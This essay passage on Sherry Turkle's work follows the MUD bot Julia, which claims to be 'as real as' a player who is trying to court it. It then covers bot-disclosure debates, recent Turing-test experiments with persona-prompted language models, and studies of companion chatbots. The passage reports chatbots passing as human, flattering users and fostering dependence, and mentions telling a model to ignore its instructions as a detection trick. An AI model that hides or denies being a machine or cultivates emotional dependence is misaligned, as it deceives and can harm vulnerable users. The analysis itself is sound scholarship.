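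The next day Barry asked whether Julia was synthetic. Julia said that it couldn't understand him, and the word "synthetic" appears in none of the patterns that Foner prints. He asked again whether it was real, and it claimed to be as real as he was. Then he asked about its speed once more, adding "How do you do it", and Julia replied that it had PMS. The words "how do you do" had probably triggered a reply meant for questions about its health. Barry promised to leave it alone while it had "this chemical imbalance".

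On July 21 Julia asked Barry whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer. The question sounds like a line written for contest judges, but Barry concluded that Julia was real. Julia said that it wanted a child someday and, after he agreed, announced the date and time. Barry asked for the honor of fathering the child. After some talk of hockey, he wrote that he gave up and asked Julia to confirm that it was fake. Julia answered that it couldn't tell him that.

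The next day, Barry asked a roomful of players how Julia could type so fast. One told him twice that it was macros, or stored commands. Barry said he needed to do some programming. He may have finally understood that Julia was a program, or he may have thought she was a woman using macros to save typing. Mauldin was not sure Barry ever worked it out, and Foner wrote that he couldn't tell whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one.

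The log is weak evidence of Julia's ability. Barry noticed Julia's inhuman speed on four of the seven days in the log and complained that the program kept repeating itself. But its failures suited the part it was playing. Shieber describes the same advantage in PARRY, an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, because they would expect irrelevant and unresponsive answers from someone with paranoia. On a MUD, where men pestered anyone with a woman's name, a woman who gave curt replies and changed the subject would not have seemed strange.

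Lara was a newcomer to a MUD called DruidMUCK who planned to teach third or fourth grade. When Foner interviewed her, she had known Julia for a few days and thought Julia was a person. She told him that Julia really wanted to talk about hockey. She was puzzled that such a fan had never heard of the Stanley Cup, and that Julia had asked her twice, days apart, whether she liked hockey. She had wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down syndrome. Lara had tried to be patient, but she began to avoid Julia after a couple of conversations.

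After the interview, Lara talked to Julia for another half hour or more and realized within ten minutes that it was a program because of its repeated questions. She already had reason to suspect this, since Foner had just been asking about Julia's oddities and she had a friend who was writing a similar program. She also checked her conclusion with someone who knew.

She said that when she found out Julia was a bot, she felt a little fright, giddiness, excitement, curiosity and pride. Machines intimidated her, and she questioned Julia on many subjects to make sure she knew more than it did. When Foner asked how she would feel about a bot so good that she could never tell, she used words such as "hollow" and "out of control of the situation". She said she would be cordial to a bot but would not try to be its friend, because it could not become attached to her and the effort would be wasted.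 She wanted whoever she was talking to to understand her through empathy rather than "some programmers directions". Turkle had found this romantic reaction among adults and children in the early 1980s, and meeting Julia seems only to have strengthened it.

### From what bots are to how they should behave

In her 1994 article, Turkle points out that players would ask a bot for directions, tell it a joke or order a drink from it at a virtual bar before they knew it was a program. They had unintentionally run a Turing test, and the program had passed. In an electronic discussion group based at MIT, even experienced programmers admitted that this had left them bewildered. They argued over whether a program could be an "I", as people had argued about computers for years.

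Turkle also heard players discussing two newer subjects. One was "full disclosure", whether bots should have to announce that they were artificial. Players knew this was an awkward demand to make on a MUD, where men played women and some people played robots. The other was how a bot should behave, which included whether it was rude or kind and whether it helped or disrupted the community. Turkle thought that people everywhere might come to talk this way once machines routinely passed for human. She compared them to the hero of *Blade Runner*, whose job is to hunt androids. By the end of the film, he cares less about telling androids from people than about thanking one for saving his life and running away with another.

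Foner's evidence fits this only in part. Experienced players, he found, were at ease with the blurred line between people and programs and mostly paid it little attention. But about half of the players Kozierok met in her first two or three hours with Julia went out of their way to warn her that it was a bot. Players also had a trick for spotting bots without speaking to them. Bots were usually the first to reconnect after a MUD crashed, so players were suspicious of whoever had been connected longest, and called that place on the list of players "the 'bot spot". (It was not a perfect trick. On one MUD the character in that place was a human friend of Foner's, whose computer reconnected automatically.)

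The old question and the new ones are also less separate than Turkle makes them sound. Players who want bots to identify themselves still care what the bots are. Foner suggests a better distinction when he says that it makes little difference what another character is until one is about to put a lot of energy into talking to it. A player can take Julia at interface value when asking for directions to the library, but not when looking for a friend, as Lara was, or a lover, as Barry was.

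Disclosure would also have had a practical benefit. Foner thinks that Julia's humanlike conversation generally made it more useful, because people tried out questions on it that they would never have looked up in a manual. But it made Julia less useful to Lara, who thought she was dealing with a boring person and so never found out that Julia could give directions and carry messages.

People who knew Julia was a program and liked it anyway are better evidence for Turkle's argument than those it fooled. Linda Julien, a programmer and experienced player, told Foner that she really missed Julia, which had been offline for months. Foner thought she spoke of it as one might speak of a pet rather than a lost pair of pliers. Weizenbaum's students had similarly liked ELIZA while knowing it was a program.

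Turkle found a similar readiness to accept computer psychotherapy, which students had become more comfortable with by the 1990s. One of her examples is a program called Depression 2.0. Publishers Weekly's review, *Life on the Screen*, describes it as a set of tutorials meant to make users more aware of self-defeating attitudes. Going by that description, a person could accept Depression 2.0 as they would a self-help book, without believing that it understood them. The example therefore shows less about the boundary between people and machines than Julien's remark does. Turkle later wrote in Psychotherapy Networker's *The Empathy Gap* that some clients may be comfortable letting a phone app do part of what a therapist once did.

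### What controlled tests have found

Anecdotes such as Barry's do not show how often people mistake a program for a person, which depends heavily on what they expect. Mark Humphrys, who put a chat program online as a student in 1989, argues in *How my program passed the Turing Test* that a real test required surprise and conversations with strangers. In a laboratory experiment, all the participants know that a machine is involved, so there is no surprise, but researchers can count the mistakes.

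In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people talk with one partner for five minutes and then judge whether it was human. The participants judged ELIZA to be human 22 per cent of the time, the language model GPT-4 54 per cent and actual people 67 per cent, so they mistook people for machines about a third of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports later experiments that were closer to Turing's own version. An interrogator used a split screen to talk with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. If interrogators guessed at random, they would pick each about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some of the language models received a "persona"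 prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later experiment used 15-minute games and had 205 participants.

| Program | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
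| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

The three models with a persona passed, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Even people looking for a machine chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in nearly a quarter of short games. It is therefore not very surprising that Julia, which had far more replies to draw on, fooled some players, such as Barry, who suspected nothing.

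Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Julia's insults may have helped it pass as human in the same way. In 1991, at least one Loebner judge decided that a woman must be a computer because no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Interrogators compare what they read with their own idea of a machine, which changes over time.

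The models' success does not depend on English or on American interrogators. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and expected the model to fail. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is a small number, but the 178 judgments people made after single questions were similar, with 66 right and 70 wrong. Judges did worst when they relied on style, such as colloquial Finnish, which many took as a sign of a human.

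*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) is the recent experiment that most resembles a MUD. In it, 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and all acted as judges. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

Lara needed ten minutes and a few repeated questions to realize that Julia was a program. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, an extra ten minutes did not enable interrogators to identify the models, and neither frequent use of chatbots nor knowledge of how they work made people more accurate. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, which few people would do to a stranger they hoped to befriend. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The case for disclosing that a bot is a bot is stronger now than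 when MUD players debated it, because those players could usually tell for themselves.

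## How the book was received and how Turkle's view changed, 1995 to 2026

*Wired*, the best-known magazine of the early internet, put Turkle on its cover in April 1996, according to Edge's *Digerati*. The issue included Pamela McCorduck's profile of her, "Sex, Lies and Avatars". In November 1995, the *Boston Globe* had run an article headlined "High Priestess of Cyberspace". Headlines like these help explain why people came to remember *Life on the Screen* as a celebration of life online, although reviewers at the time were more measured.

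The reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* (1995) found many of Turkle's insights "nothing new" but valued the book for relying so heavily on actual users' experience. *Publishers Weekly* called it "unsettling". The reviewer for the *Wilson Quarterly* saw in the book an affinity with the net-surfing view of the world but also a persistent "real-life bias", and took seriously Turkle's warning that the boundary between life and simulation might blur or disappear.

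The most searching review is *Anthropology of Cyberspace*, by Robert M. Young, a psychotherapist and historian of science who reviewed the book for *Wired*'s British edition. He thought it the best book yet on what computers and the net meant for people's lives. He was most struck by the case of a woman who had lost a leg in an accident and played a MUD character who had also lost one. By his account, playing the character gave her enough confidence to start meeting people in person, including possible partners.

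Young nevertheless disagreed "fundamentally" with Turkle's conclusion. He wrote that courts and novels both depend on there being one self to hold responsible, and that embracing a fragmented self was "a counsel of despair". He also argued from object relations theory, on which Turkle herself drew, that a person may contain any number of damaged inner figures but that a single unconscious process underlies them all.

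The two agreed more than this suggests, since Turkle also thought that a healthy person feels like one person. Young's other complaint has held up better. He thought she had not been conscientious enough about moral and political issues, and pointed out that she wrote almost nothing about pornography, email forums or how businesses and militias used the net. Much of what later changed her mind came from businesses, which sold the phones, ran the social networks and built the robots.

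Academics read the book with different interests. Cynthia Haynes, a writing teacher, reviewed it for the journal *Kairos* in *Identity in the Age of the Internet*. She saw the virtual communities Turkle described as a challenge to teachers to learn about such places themselves. Wellman's *The Road to Utopia and Dystopia on the Information Highway* (1997) reviewed it for sociologists along with five other books, including Howard Rheingold's *The Virtual Community* and Clifford Stoll's *Silicon Snake Oil*. The sharpest academic criticism came later, from researchers such as Schiano and Kendall.

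### Machines that ask for care

Turkle's own doubts grew out of her work on toys. In *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle* (Nolan and Turkle, 2012), she said that the AI she had studied for her first two books on computers was an attempt to make machines smart. Around 1995, as she was finishing *Life on the Screen*, she began to notice that builders of "sociable" robots wanted instead to convince people that a machine was sentient and cared about them. Their robots made eye contact, said a person's name and followed the person's movements, none of which required much intelligence.

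The simplest example was the Tamagotchi, a virtual creature on a tiny screen that children carried around in the late 1990s. Julia had seldom spoken unless a player addressed it, but a Tamagotchi prompted its owner to feed it, amuse it and clean up after it. Turkle said that people "love what they nurture", and she found that children became attached to a Tamagotchi because they were looking after it.

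Turkle then studied children with each new machine as it came out, including the Furby (a furry talking toy), Sony's robot dog Aibo and a robotic doll called My Real Baby. Later she studied robots in nursing homes. She called such machines "relational artifacts" because their makers design them to seem to have a relationship with the user.

Whenever Turkle studied a robot, she ran a parallel study with a doll. A girl who feels guilty about breaking her mother's china may put her Barbie in detention. The doll does nothing, so the child can project whatever is on her mind onto it. A robot can start a conversation and voice an opinion, which leaves less room for the child's own story. Turkle described this as a change from a psychology of projection to a psychology of engagement.

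This work led her to worry about robots well before she worried about the internet. The interview *Technology and Human Vulnerability* (2003) mentioned children bonding with artificial pets that ask for affection. Her 2004 article on psychoanalysis described new relationships that treat machines as subjects, "albeit problematically". But in *Computers and the Human Spirit* (2004), she still wrote that on the internet "the obese have a chance to be slender", much as she had in the 1990s.

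### *Alone Together* and the phone

By the time of *Alone Together* (2011), she was worried about both. The first half of the book is about robots and the second about social networks and phones. In Psychotherapy Networker's *Cyberspaced* (2011), she said that her early books had been "very upbeat" and that she had not foreseen how intense people's bond with the internet would become.

Three developments in online life had changed her view. One was the phone. She had pictured the internet of the mid-1990s as a place people went to experiment, but a phone was always on and always with its owner. Children told her they wanted their parents' full attention and did not get it. One said his father used to watch football with him but now scrolled through messages until there was a big play.

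People were also increasingly online as themselves. On Facebook, they used their own names, and their audience included old classmates and colleagues. This removed the anonymity that the identity workshop had depended on. Turkle said that online life had become "a life of continual performance".

The third was that the record was permanent. She admitted that in 1995 she had not focused on the possibility that someone could record everything a person did online and trace it to them.

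Her judgment of invented characters had also become harsher. In 2012 she described a man who played a helpful elephant in Second Life, a graphical online world. He spent many hours a week talking to a character who claimed to be a young French woman contemplating suicide, and helping her gave him much of his self-respect. He became very upset when Turkle suggested that the woman might be an 80-year-old man in a Miami nursing home. In the 1995 book, players learned about gender partly through not knowing who was behind a character. In 2012 Turkle used the same uncertainty to show that people do not know what they have, or what they owe, in an online friendship.

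Turkle objected to the volume and speed of texting, not to typed messages themselves. Just before the first talk of her book tour, she received a text from her daughter, which she said was "like a kiss". She worried about teenagers who sent thousands of texts a month and had little time left for conversation or for being alone. That worry is reasonable, but no number of interviews can show that texting caused the loss. The children interviewed also complained about their parents at least as much as about phones.

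### Was it a conversion?

Turkle is usually described as an enthusiast in 1995 and a critic by 2011, and she has described herself the same way. In her 2012 TED talk, "Connected, but alone?", she recalled speaking at TED in 1996, when she had just written a book celebrating life on the internet. She had been excited then by the idea that people would use what they learned about themselves online to live better lives offline. Now, she said, technology was taking people where they did not want to go.

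Turkle had also called *Alone Together* a book of repentance. When James Nolan asked her about that in the spring of 2012, she said the description was "probably on the strong side". She said she had expressed reservations in both earlier books, particularly about people getting stuck in simulated worlds simpler than the real one.

The 1995 text supports this. Stewart, one of its main cases, is stuck in just this way, and a late chapter is titled "Virtuality and Its Discontents". According to Elon University's excerpts, the book reported the fears of "apocalyptic" writers about social fragmentation and more widespread surveillance, and an endnote quoted a user of the WELL, an early online community, who called virtual sex "the ultimate in alienation". In both places, however, Turkle was reporting other people's warnings rather than giving her own.

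In *Life on the Screen*, Turkle compared the person who explores virtual worlds with an anthropologist, who comes back from a foreign culture better able to understand the artifices of home. She was hopeful about people who came back and thought about what they had found. Phones made coming back much harder, so she could become more pessimistic without giving up what she had said about MUDs. In 2012 she still said that experimenting with identity "goes on".

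Turkle was uneasy about some of it in the 1990s too. She once came across an online character called Dr Sherry, a "cyberpsychologist" who interviewed users. She had not created the character, and she told Ochert in 1999 that finding it had left her feeling that a little piece of her history was "spinning out of control".

She did change her mind about machines, though. In the same 1999 interview, she said that AI researchers had spent years on whether intelligent machines were "really, really" intelligent, but that the question no longer mattered much because people behaved as if they were. She said that someone who had fallen in love with a computer would "not really" care. By 2012, people often put a similar argument to her, asking why a grandmother shouldn't be given a robot if it was good enough that she couldn't tell the difference. Turkle replied that it mattered very much, and that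 "our humanity is at stake".

Turkle made the same observation both times, but by the second she had particular people in mind. One was a man who felt less guilty leaving his mother with a robot than leaving her staring at a wall. Another was an 11-year-old boy who asked, about a robot for his grandfather, "don't we have people for these jobs?"

She was still fairly optimistic. She said in 2011 that, unlike with global warming, there was time to work it out, because the robots would not look after anyone's parents unless people bought them.

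### *Artificial Intimacy*

Fifteen years later, she calls the situation "a state of emergency". *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines* came out on September 29, 2026. Becky Hogge, in a *Financial Times* review quoted in MIT News' *Artificial Intimacy*, describes a book built around childhood, adolescence, love, work and death.

Turkle told Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that "using the first person is the original sin of chatbots". She thinks people are wired to hear a voice that says "I" as a person, but that nobody is there. When the user gets up from the conversation, she says, the program "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself".

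She goes on to argue in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026) that a chatbot can only pretend to have empathy, but that for many people the pretense becomes "empathy enough". They then begin to judge friends and family against the always supportive chatbot and find them lacking. *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy* (Cole, 2026) quotes the book on the last step in the argument, that people who talk to chatbots lose the skills they need for dealing with humans, "so chatbots start to feel like a better option".

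She thinks business and politics both push people towards AI for friendship and therapy. Companies want to hold people's attention, and she called Mark Zuckerberg's plan to make up for a shortage of friends with AI "a very dark endgame". She told Perfas that governments are cutting therapy and social work while technology companies offer artificial therapists to fill the gap.

Some of Turkle's criticism is about how companies have designed today's chatbots, such as their flattery, which the companies could change. Her statement that a user "can make no mistakes" with a chatbot is too strong, since chatbots do correct people. Banning chatbots from saying "I" might also achieve less than she hopes. ELIZA said little about itself, but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, according to Gleick in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*.

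Turkle's own experiment suggests the same thing. Her mother, Harriet, died in 1968 of a cancer she had hidden from Turkle. So (2026) recounts in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* that a research associate gave Turkle's memoir to ChatGPT and told it to play Harriet. Its answers were sentimental and full of clichés. Turkle knew it was a chatbot, but she could not take her eyes off the screen and found herself asking it why it had left her father, as if it were Harriet.

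Reviewers differ on how the new book relates to the old ones. In the *New Republic*, So stresses continuity, writing that Turkle saw unusually early that computers would reach into people's inner lives, and that much of the current debate is on ground "she first mapped". Cole, who modeled her own reporting on *Life on the Screen* because it described people's online lives without judging them, writes that "something has shifted". In the *New York Times*, Jennifer Szalai focuses on the present, writing that people have let chatbots into "some of the most private recesses of our emotional lives", a passage quoted in MIT News' *Why Confiding Your Woes to a Robot Isn’t Going to Help*.

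Turkle encourages both readings. She told Hayes that she had followed one story for decades, from the first hackers she met to people who are now "alone with machines". She also called the book "Sherry Turkle Unplugged" and said she argues with "no restraint" that children are most at risk.

The book also reverses her old description of the computer as a second self. Turkle discusses the "digital twin", an AI agent that works from its own picture of the person it serves, and tells the reader, "Now you're the second self." Dr Sherry was an early and much cruder version of such a twin.

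### Evidence on companion chatbots

Turkle makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that offering people care from something that cannot care is wrong, or at least undignified. No survey could refute this, and she would presumably hold to it even if chatbots cured loneliness. The second is that talking to chatbots makes people worse at being with one another, which researchers can test.

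MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy*, the description of the book by Turkle's department, says that over 70 per cent of teenagers and nearly a third of American adults "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found a lower figure for companionship. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). People can also use a chatbot in either of these ways without relying on it.

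Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, as Turkle would expect, but lonely people may be more likely to seek company from AI. About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so chatbots have probably not replaced friends for most of them. This does not show whether those friendships have become worse.

Experiments can better separate cause from effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

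This result is the closest to Turkle's claim, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The randomized comparisons had mixed results. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one helped or harmed people. It also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time in which to lose a social skill.

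Some users are sure that they benefit. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in May 2026 about long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which he renamed Claudia. He gave it a novel he was writing and was moved by how subtly it seemed to understand the book. He wrote that he treats it as he would "a very intelligent friend" and feels uncomfortable about trying its patience with too many questions. Gleick, reviewing *Artificial Intimacy*, cites this as a case of the ELIZA effect and suggests that Dawkins has "gone a bit mad".

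Dawkins may well be wrong that Claude is conscious, but he may still be right that the conversations are good for him. He does not behave like someone losing the habit of considering others, since he is considerate even to a program. But he is in his eighties and learned that habit from people. Turkle fears most for children who might start talking to chatbots before they have learned it.
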